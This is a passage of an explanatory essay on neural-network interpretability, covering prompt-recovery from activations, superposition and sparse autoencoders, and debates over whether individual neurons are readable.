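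The best formal support for the access view comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026), which proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. If two different prompts could leave identical activations, the network would have lost information about its input, which would be a serious obstacle to inspection. The result holds even though several steps in a transformer look as if they could lose this information. Normalisation, for example, gives the same result for (3, 4) and (6, 8).

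A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows the idea. Suppose its final value is $w^2$ for one prompt and $2w + 3$ for another. The two prompts collide only if

$$w^2 - 2w - 3 = 0,$$

which happens at $w = 3$ and $w = -1$ and nowhere else. If $w$ is a real number drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of hitting exactly one of those two values is zero. The proof extends this reasoning to a whole transformer:

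1. Every operation in the model is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind called real-analytic. The squared distance between two prompts' final vectors is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it.
2. To rule out "zero for all weights", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ at an early token, for instance, an attention head can copy that token's information to the last position.
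3. Developers start training from random weights, so a collision at the start has probability zero. The number of possible prompts up to a fixed length is finite, and the same therefore holds for all pairs together.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into one of the thin sets. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

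Someone could build an exception by hand by giving two tokens identical starting vectors, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing in the model. The theorem rules out such cases only for models with random starting weights and ordinary training.

The proof also treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, which no computer stores. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that low-precision training and the common practice of clipping large gradients both fall outside this idealisation. With finite precision, some collisions are unavoidable. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, each taking 16 bits in bfloat16, so it can have at most 2^65,536 different values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors once prompts exceed roughly 3,900 tokens. Nearly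 all those prompts would be gibberish, and nobody is likely to find a colliding pair by accident.

Tests on real models support this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer they checked. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

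The effect of quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits, depends on which numbers are stored this way. When Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, the vectors stayed distinct. Von Strauss kept the weights unchanged and rounded the activations after the run. At 8 bits, none of the sampled prompts collided, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Two vectors stay distinct if rounding moves each by less than half the distance between them. With 4 bits, each entry has only about 16 possible levels, spread over a range set by the largest activation in the layer, so rounding can move a vector a long way. A less crude rounding scheme would probably cause fewer collisions.

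### Recovering the prompt with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the activations at one layer. It needs the model's weights and the vector at every token position. (The final vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.)

SIPIT relies on the fact that the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Given the saved vectors from a run on "A report about the Impressionists", the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens for the first position until one produces the saved vector, which gives "A". It then keeps "A" fixed and tries candidates for the second position until "report" matches, and so on to the end.

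For a prompt of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, SIPIT would need at most 320,000 trials. It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On a version of Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights, it tested an average of 0.19% of the vocabulary, or about 61 tokens per position. On GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller model, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on another 100 prompts with GPT-2 and also recovered every one.

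The algorithm still finds the right token despite small numerical differences, such as those caused by batch size, if the error in the saved vector is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' vectors. The clearest practical consequence is for privacy, because a company that stores a user's activations has in effect stored the user's text.

### What the recovered prompt leaves out

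Recovering the prompt does little to help an analyst understand the model, since the analyst usually typed it in. The vectors from the Impressionists run can be traced back to the exact prompt, and a reader who knows English can see that "report" is singular. But that inference relies on the reader's knowledge of grammar. It doesn't show whether the model represents the subject's number, or how that would affect the probability of "has".

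The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has learned no grammar or facts and its output is noise, yet every prompt can still be identified from its activations. Injectivity therefore can't show that a model has interpreted its input.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that if a probe fails to find something about the input, "it is not because the information is missing". This is useful to know, but it also makes a probe's success less informative. If the activations determine the whole prompt, then some calculation, however complicated, can recover any property of the prompt from them. The property matters only if later layers use it, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe doesn't measure this.

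Measurements suggest that information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, compared the directions in which activations differ between prompts with the directions in which a small change most affects the model's predictions. Five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means that the two coincide. Much of the difference between prompts therefore lies along directions to which the next-token prediction is not especially sensitive, though it might still affect later tokens.

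### A microprocessor as a test of brain science

Researchers can see much more of a network than of a brain, which suggests that networks should be easier to understand. But *If Anyone Builds It* maintains that neuroscientists know more about brains than AI researchers know about their models. It gives no measure of this, and it accepts that neuroscience is an older and far better-funded field. A cleaner test would apply neuroscientists' methods, with perfect access, to a system that people already understand.

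Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran such a test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64; a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from this wiring diagram gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of running. The simulator is accurate enough to play the original games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

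They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain, and checked whether each game would still start. Many of these lesions made no difference, and many others stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, but the transistors involved were not specific to that game. The transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add binary digits, which any program can use, so a researcher who inferred from these results that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. Another analysis found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the pixels on the screen, though their function is not to compute brightness. The methods found many patterns in the data, but they did not recover the organisation of the chip that an engineer would describe.

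The simulated chip is deterministic, every variable is visible and every experiment is repeatable, yet standard analyses gave misleading answers. This is good evidence that having complete records of a system does not guarantee understanding it. It is also a reason for caution about ablation in language models, which is a similarly crude method.

The comparison is weaker as a prediction about networks, because researchers can study networks with better tools than lesions and correlations. Activation patching on the chip would mean running two programs that are identical except that one adds 2 and 3 and the other adds 2 and 4, then copying the state of selected wires from one run to the other. That would have a fair chance of locating the adding circuit, unlike checking whether a game still starts after a lesion. Researchers can also use gradients to estimate the effect of every small change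 to a network at once, which they can't do for a digital chip because its transistors are either on or off.

Jonas and Kording could tell that the "Donkey Kong transistor" was a mistaken interpretation because people had designed the processor and knew how it worked. But nobody has a design for a trained language model to check an interpretation against, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed unless further experiments exposed it.

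## The view that features must be separated from the neurons they share

An engineer can explain a processor in terms of parts such as adders and registers. The parts of a language model are less clear. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. Many researchers concluded from such cases that a neuron's activation usually mixes several features, and that analysts have to separate them before they can interpret anything.

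Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed most of the theory behind this view in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they worked out when a network gains by storing more features than it has neurons. They wanted to make activations readable, and they also hoped that a full list of a network's features might let researchers show that certain kinds of computation, such as deliberate deception, don't occur anywhere in it.

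### Three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature has a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If the directions can overlap slightly, their number can grow exponentially with *n*, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold far more features than neurons.

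Two neurons are enough to show the principle, although the overlaps are much larger than in a real layer. Suppose a model represents "the text is in French" along the direction (1, 0), "it is about cookery" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "it is about chess" along (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from a single point, these directions have length 1 and equal angles between them, so their tips form an equilateral triangle. Elhage and colleagues expect this triangle to be the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features.

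French raises the first neuron's activation by 1, while cookery and chess each lower it by 0.5. (Activations can be negative here, as they can in models that use SwiGLU.) If its activation is −0.5, an analyst can't tell from this neuron alone whether the text is about cookery or chess. Cookery also affects both neurons, so neither represents it alone.

To read a feature's strength, one multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Rounded, the results are:

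| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | French read-out | Cookery read-out | Chess read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cookery | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French and cookery | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only French is active, its own read-out is correct, but the other two come out at −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it and leaves (1, 0, 0). With a French recipe, French and cookery are both active. ReLU removes the −1 for chess, and the read-out picks the right two features but gives each only half its true strength.

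### When sharing neurons pays off

Whether these errors are worth accepting depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is independently on at strength 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise off. The network could have one neuron for French, one for cookery and none for chess. If its output for chess were always the average, *p*, its expected squared error would be *p*(1 − *p*).

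The three overlapping directions cause no error when one feature is on. When two are on, ReLU leaves each at 0.5 instead of 1, for a squared error of 0.5. When all three are on, the directions cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and the error is 3. There are three possible pairs, so the expected error is

$$1.5\,p^2(1-p) + 3\,p^3.$$

If each feature is on in 10% of texts, sharing has an expected error of 0.0165, compared with 0.09 for ignoring chess. If each is on in 50% of texts, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two strategies have equal error when each feature is on in one third of texts.

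Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on small networks that had to compress a list of made-up features and then rebuild it. Each feature was zero with some chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of feature strengths, the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $h$ is the shorter hidden vector and $x'$ is the rebuilt list. The second step is the same read-out as in the table, with an adjustable constant $b$ for each feature. Training reduced the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, giving more weight to features that the researchers had marked as important.

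One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In other tests, networks switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to representing it in a shared dimension. Elhage and colleagues compare this switch to a phase change such as freezing.

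The same network without ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. In the three-feature example, it would keep the −0.5 errors even when only French was active. ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative $b$ can also remove small positive overlaps.

These networks had no real neurons, because rotating their hidden vector would have changed nothing. When Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well, frequently active features each got their own neuron and rare features shared neurons. Some networks had both dedicated and shared neurons. Another network used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of up to 100 features. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare, the network used polysemantic neurons to approximate more.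 Computing this way is more demanding than storage, at least for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, cite a proof that a network able to compute every task in such a family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

The argument that real language models do the same is indirect. Many things a model could usefully represent are very rare in text. Elhage and colleagues mention people with a small public presence, such as several of themselves, whose names probably occur less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time. Superposition is therefore plausible, and it fits the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons that researchers had already seen in real networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how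 far their toy results generalise.

### One activation, several readings

If language models do use superposition, even an exact record leaves an ambiguity. The French recipe has feature strengths (1, 1, 0) and produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). Now suppose the strengths are (2, 2, 1), for a recipe with a good deal of French and cookery and some chess:

$$2(1, 0) + 2(-0.5, 0.87) + 1(-0.5, -0.87) = (0.5, 0.87).$$

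The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the activation. Recording the activation to more decimal places wouldn't show whether the strengths had been raised.

This is consistent with the proof that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, because two actual prompts would hardly ever produce feature strengths that match so exactly. But an analyst who sees (0.5, 0.87) has to infer the feature strengths, and can't tell from the vector alone whether chess is one of the active features.

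To choose between the readings, the analyst has to assume something about the features. If strengths can't be negative and few features are active at once, the best answer is (1, 1, 0), which uses two features instead of three. The assumption that few features are active is called sparsity. It will usually give the right answer if most texts involve few features, but it would give the wrong one for a French recipe that mentions chess.

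Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when this kind of inference works. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear read-out that handles every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active at once, while methods that search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width roughly proportional to the number itself. Shi and colleagues therefore count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a specified kind of decoder can recover them. By this definition, whether a layer has superposition depends partly on how powerful the specified decoder is.

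Overlapping directions also make the weights harder to read. A later neuron that detects French would have the input vector (1, 0). The dot product of this vector and the chess direction is −0.5, so chess appears to suppress the French detector. This connection exists only because the two features share a neuron. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such connections as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt. They turned to graphs of single prompts, such as the one for "DAG", mainly to avoid this problem, since the connection from chess has no effect on a French text with no chess in it.

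### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

So far the analyst has known the three directions and had to find only the strengths. In a language model, both are unknown. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches: train models without superposition, find the directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the standard tool for the second approach.

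An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and gives a strength for every feature in a long list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ checks for one feature, and $b_e$ works as a threshold below which the feature counts as absent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1. Together, the directions form the feature dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. The vector $b_d$ is a fixed offset, subtracted at the start and added back at the end.

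Training adjusts all these numbers over millions or billions of recorded activations to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the total strength of the active features. The procedure does not label the SAE's features, so an analyst works out what each feature means afterwards by looking at the texts on which its $f_i$ is high.

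If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the dictionary already contains the French, cookery and chess directions, both (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) rebuild (0.5, 0.87) perfectly. The first has a penalty of 0.2 and the second 0.5, so training favours the first. Without the penalty, the two would be equally good.

The penalty also makes an SAE underestimate the strength of features. On a purely French text, a reading of 1, the true strength, has no error and a penalty of 0.1. A reading of 0.95 has an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a lower total of 0.0975. For a feature with a true strength below 0.05, the total is lowest at a reading of 0. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter, more readable lists of active features but a less accurate reconstruction of the activation.

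Penalizing long lists can even produce new mixtures. If French recipes are common, the SAE could use a dictionary entry for the direction (0.5, 0.87), which represents "French and cookery" together. Using that entry at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 0.1, half the penalty for reporting the two features separately. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this effect mathematically and finds that it depends on how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Two unrelated features that are each active in 90% of texts would still occur together in 81% of them. The paper also finds the effect in both small and large dictionaries.

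The encoder only computes one weighted sum per feature and applies ReLU. In the three-feature example, no encoder of this form returns the correct strengths for every text with one or two active features. Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple design to more powerful methods, partly because it can handle very large amounts of data. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model's own layers can.

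### The 2023 demonstration

Bricken and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, were the first to show in detail that an SAE could make a language model's MLP layer more readable. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest model that has such a layer. They recorded 8 billion activation vectors from it and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on them. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

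One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Setting the feature to a high value after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" changed the model's output as expected.

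Nobody would have found the Arabic feature by inspecting neurons one at a time. Its direction has substantial entries for 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues point out that this mixture makes sense as superposition, because a text is rarely in several languages at once. They also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and found a very similar Arabic feature in it. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

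They had chosen this feature because it was easy to study. To judge typical ones, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at samples from the whole range of activation, since a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when only its strongest responses are examined. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was only 162 features and neurons, and the sole rater was a member of the team. But a test without human judges also favored features. A version of Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, and a language model then used it to predict which tokens the feature or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing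 would score 50%.

The features might still have reflected patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned. To check this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the result. It mostly found features for single tokens, along with others that made little sense, so training had evidently added structure. However, a one-layer model is much simpler than a modern one, and when the main dictionary's output replaced the layer's real activations, the model kept only 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

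Later comparisons on larger models have also found that SAEs reduce mixing but don't eliminate it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well individual units distinguish four categories of news article, on a scale from 0 to 1. The units of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, averaged 0.37. An SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.65, and one with about 65,000 averaged 0.71. In a test with four parts of speech, about 38% of the model's most active units were common to all four, compared with about 18% for the smaller SAE. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because the model's "units" here are coordinates of its hidden state rather than MLP neurons, and there was never much reason to expect those coordinates to have separate meanings.

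### Features built from groups of neurons

An SAE learns its directions from scratch, and a direction may involve a little of every neuron. Shafran, Geiger and Geva wanted features that stay tied to identifiable neurons. They describe their method in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), published at a 2026 conference as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

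They arrange recorded activations in a table $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a feature by how much each neuron takes part in it. The method keeps only the largest entries in each column and sets the rest to zero, so each feature becomes a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. $Y$ holds the strength of each feature on each token, and its entries can't be negative. In the three-feature example, the columns of $Z$ would be the French, cookery and chess directions, and the French recipe's column of $Y$ would be (1, 1, 0).

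Shafran and colleagues tested the features in two models by amplifying one at a time while the model generated text. They used another language model to judge whether the text had moved toward the expected concept and was still fluent. The neuron groups did better on this test than SAE features and often better than directions computed from labelled examples. They detected concepts in text about as well as published SAEs.

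A study of the days of the week in GPT-2 suggests that features share neurons partly because their meanings are related. The groups of neurons for the seven days had a common core, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying only Monday's own neurons raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. The separation was not perfect, since amplifying Thursday's own neurons also slightly raised the score of "Wednesday".

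A neuron in the core belongs to seven features, but its meanings are related because it represents a day of the week. Some neurons may therefore be shared because they are building blocks, not because the model has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Shafran and colleagues also used at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small, so their results don't depend on superposition being true. They leave open whether the method works with thousands of features, and different random starting values may give different groups.

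### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Building blocks are one way for features to share neurons even when neurons aren't scarce. Features can also lie at right angles to one another but at an angle to the neurons, like the left and right channels in stereo radio. A neuron can also track a single concept that the analyst doesn't have.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train models without superposition. They forced activations to be sparse, in some models so strongly that only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. A network with a single neuron that can only be on or off shows why. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, is present, and that each predicts a different next token. Language models are trained to reduce a loss, which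 is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token.

If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A with certainty but splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design to prevent superposition would not be enough to give each neuron a single meaning, which is partly why they turned to SAEs.

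Some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neurons' activity on pairs of sentences in nine models with up to 70 billion weights. Sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as a money bank and a river bank, activated more of the same neurons than sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. A neuron that responds to both kinds of bank may be detecting the word itself before the model has worked out which sense applies, so its response isn't evidence that it represents two unrelated concepts.

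It is hard to say how much this explains. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for the effect in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had marked as polysemantic, which they call a conservative lower bound. The effect also weakens in later layers, after the model has done more processing to resolve the word's meaning. But SAEs don't remove it. Between 18% and 36% of the active SAE features in two models responded similarly to both senses of a word, and in GPT-2 a dictionary four times larger gave almost the same result.

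The assumption that features are directions might also be wrong in some cases. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which a feature involves several interacting dimensions, or in which the model has to apply a nonlinear function to recover it. They regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Where the assumption fails, an SAE may split one feature into several or miss it, because SAEs can only describe an activation as a sum of directions.

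Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact", partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. As evidence for superposition, they note that SAEs have recovered millions of features, many of them easier to interpret than neurons, and that altering some of those features changes a model's behaviour. But Shi and colleagues warn that when researchers kept an SAE's directions close to their random starting values, it scored nearly as well as a fully trained SAE on several of the usual tests.

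Elhage and colleagues could tell that their network had stored five features in two dimensions because they had made up the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features. Researchers can only estimate how many there are with methods such as SAEs, and they choose the size of an SAE's dictionary before training it.

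## The view that neurons can be read as they are

A model's design sets its number of neurons, and analysts can read them without choosing a dictionary size or training a second network, as they must with an SAE. Most researchers had given up on reading neurons because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, argued that it rested on misread evidence. His working hypothesis is that a network's neurons and circuits are already legible, and that most of the apparent mixtures have an ordinary explanation.

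### Two examples from an image model

The evidence comes largely from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. They studied InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers often interpret such neurons through feature visualisation, which starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image can mislead. 高 (2026), summarising Cammarata's essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur can appear in the image even when they have little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team made the procedure follow the activations that real photographs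 produce, and also looked for whatever lowered the neuron's activation most.

They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed face of a fox, a spreading jet of flame and the fan of water from a fireboat, as well as to cats and cars. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

Almost any two things have something in common, so a label broad enough to cover both cats and cars could be made up after the fact. But the V-shape reading predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not, such as a response to fireboats. It would be wrong if many V shapes did not activate the neuron, or if cats and cars with no V in the picture activated it just as strongly.

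The other example was a circuit in which a neuron that detected cars had strong connections to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. For instance, a car might activate the first and third dog neurons but not the second, a pattern that no dog produces. A later neuron could then detect cars by adding the first and third activations and subtracting the second.

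Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. He says his team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and found that the "dog" neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs had dominated the visualisations because the training photographs contain so many of them. A car seen head-on also activates these neurons, which pass the signal to both the car and the dog classification circuits. A neuron for "facing the camera" is useful for both, much as the shared weekday neurons in GPT-2 are useful for all seven days.

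This was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. If his rereading is right, the field loses its standard demonstration of superposition in a real network. Superposition could still occur in other networks, particularly language models, which have far more to represent than 1,000 kinds of photograph.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls his own explanation for neurons with several meanings recursive generalization. In his account, what a neuron detects branches into new, related meanings during training, and those can branch again. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

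In superposition, a network combines features in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so an analyst who knows one of the neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. If neurons instead gain new meanings as offshoots of existing ones, each meaning is close to another, and the analyst can find the rest by searching nearby.

The weakness of this idea is that a chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so a person could invent one even for an arbitrary pair. For example, an imaginary neuron might start by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, extend to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. The best safeguard is to check that the steps occur in order as the model trains. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has done this.

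He also tried to force superposition by giving a network too few neurons. He cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the narrow layer. According to 高, each of the ten neurons remained interpretable but responded to a wider range of features, rather than an arbitrary mixture. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others took over various kinds of round shape.

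In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, a shortage of dimensions did produce superposition. The features in those models were invented and unrelated to one another, so the networks could only drop features or let them overlap. Curves at neighbouring angles are related, so a network can save neurons by detecting "curve" instead of each angle. Whether a language model that is short of neurons behaves like the toy networks or like InceptionV1 may therefore depend on how closely related its features are. For example, the names of two obscure people, each appearing once in a million tokens, may not share a useful category.

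Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata trained the network again with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and now 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had neurons for specific cars.

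Cammarata blames the original illegibility on weak tools and on design faults that made the later layers "overflow". The result is good evidence that some illegibility is avoidable, but it is less clear how far this applies to language models. The last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into a choice among 1,000 named categories, which makes its neurons likely to match concepts that have names.

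### From 1.7% to 90%

Estimates of how many neurons in language models are interpretable have risen greatly. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description, which it then used to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The researchers scored the description by how well the guesses matched the actual activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

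Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B produced very different results. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. He thinks roughly 7% have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In SwiGLU models such as Qwen3, an activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs add opposite vectors to the residual stream. The V-shape neuron in InceptionV1 is a reason to interpret the two poles separately, but this also makes the target easier to meet. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles.

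The figures also depend on how weak an activation the analyst counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, less strongly to other voyages, and less still to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose that, of 100 passages that activate it, the 80 with the strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, the next 15 about other voyages and the last 5 about steam engines. An analyst who reads only the first 80 will count one meaning, and one who reads all 100 might count three.

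An analyst also has to decide what counts as one meaning, for example whether equivalent idioms in two languages are one or two. The tools make mistakes in both directions. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He doesn't consider any single score very important and says he kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

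The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore doesn't show growth in a single quantity, because the model, the tool and the standard all changed. Bricken and colleagues' median neuron score of 0 is no easier to compare, because their rater judged samples from the whole range of activation. Cammarata now thinks strong activations deserve the most weight. Whether he is right depends on how much weak activations affect the model's behavior.

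### How much the weak activations matter

Tigges and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 technical companion to the essay, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion weights. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations this way raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

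Discarding more than nine tenths of the activations raised the loss only slightly. A loss of 2.00, for example, would have risen to about 2.06, and the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the most positive 3% and the most negative 3% of its range.

But an average can hide a large effect on a few tokens. The average loss would rise by the same 0.058 if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the remaining 1% rose by 5.8, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely. An analyst studying unusual behaviour therefore can't assume that the weak activations can be ignored in those cases.

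*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models. The 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, a part of each layer that the model uses on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If the shared expert is counted, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

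The replication's main finding concerns size. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the 2.9% limit, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
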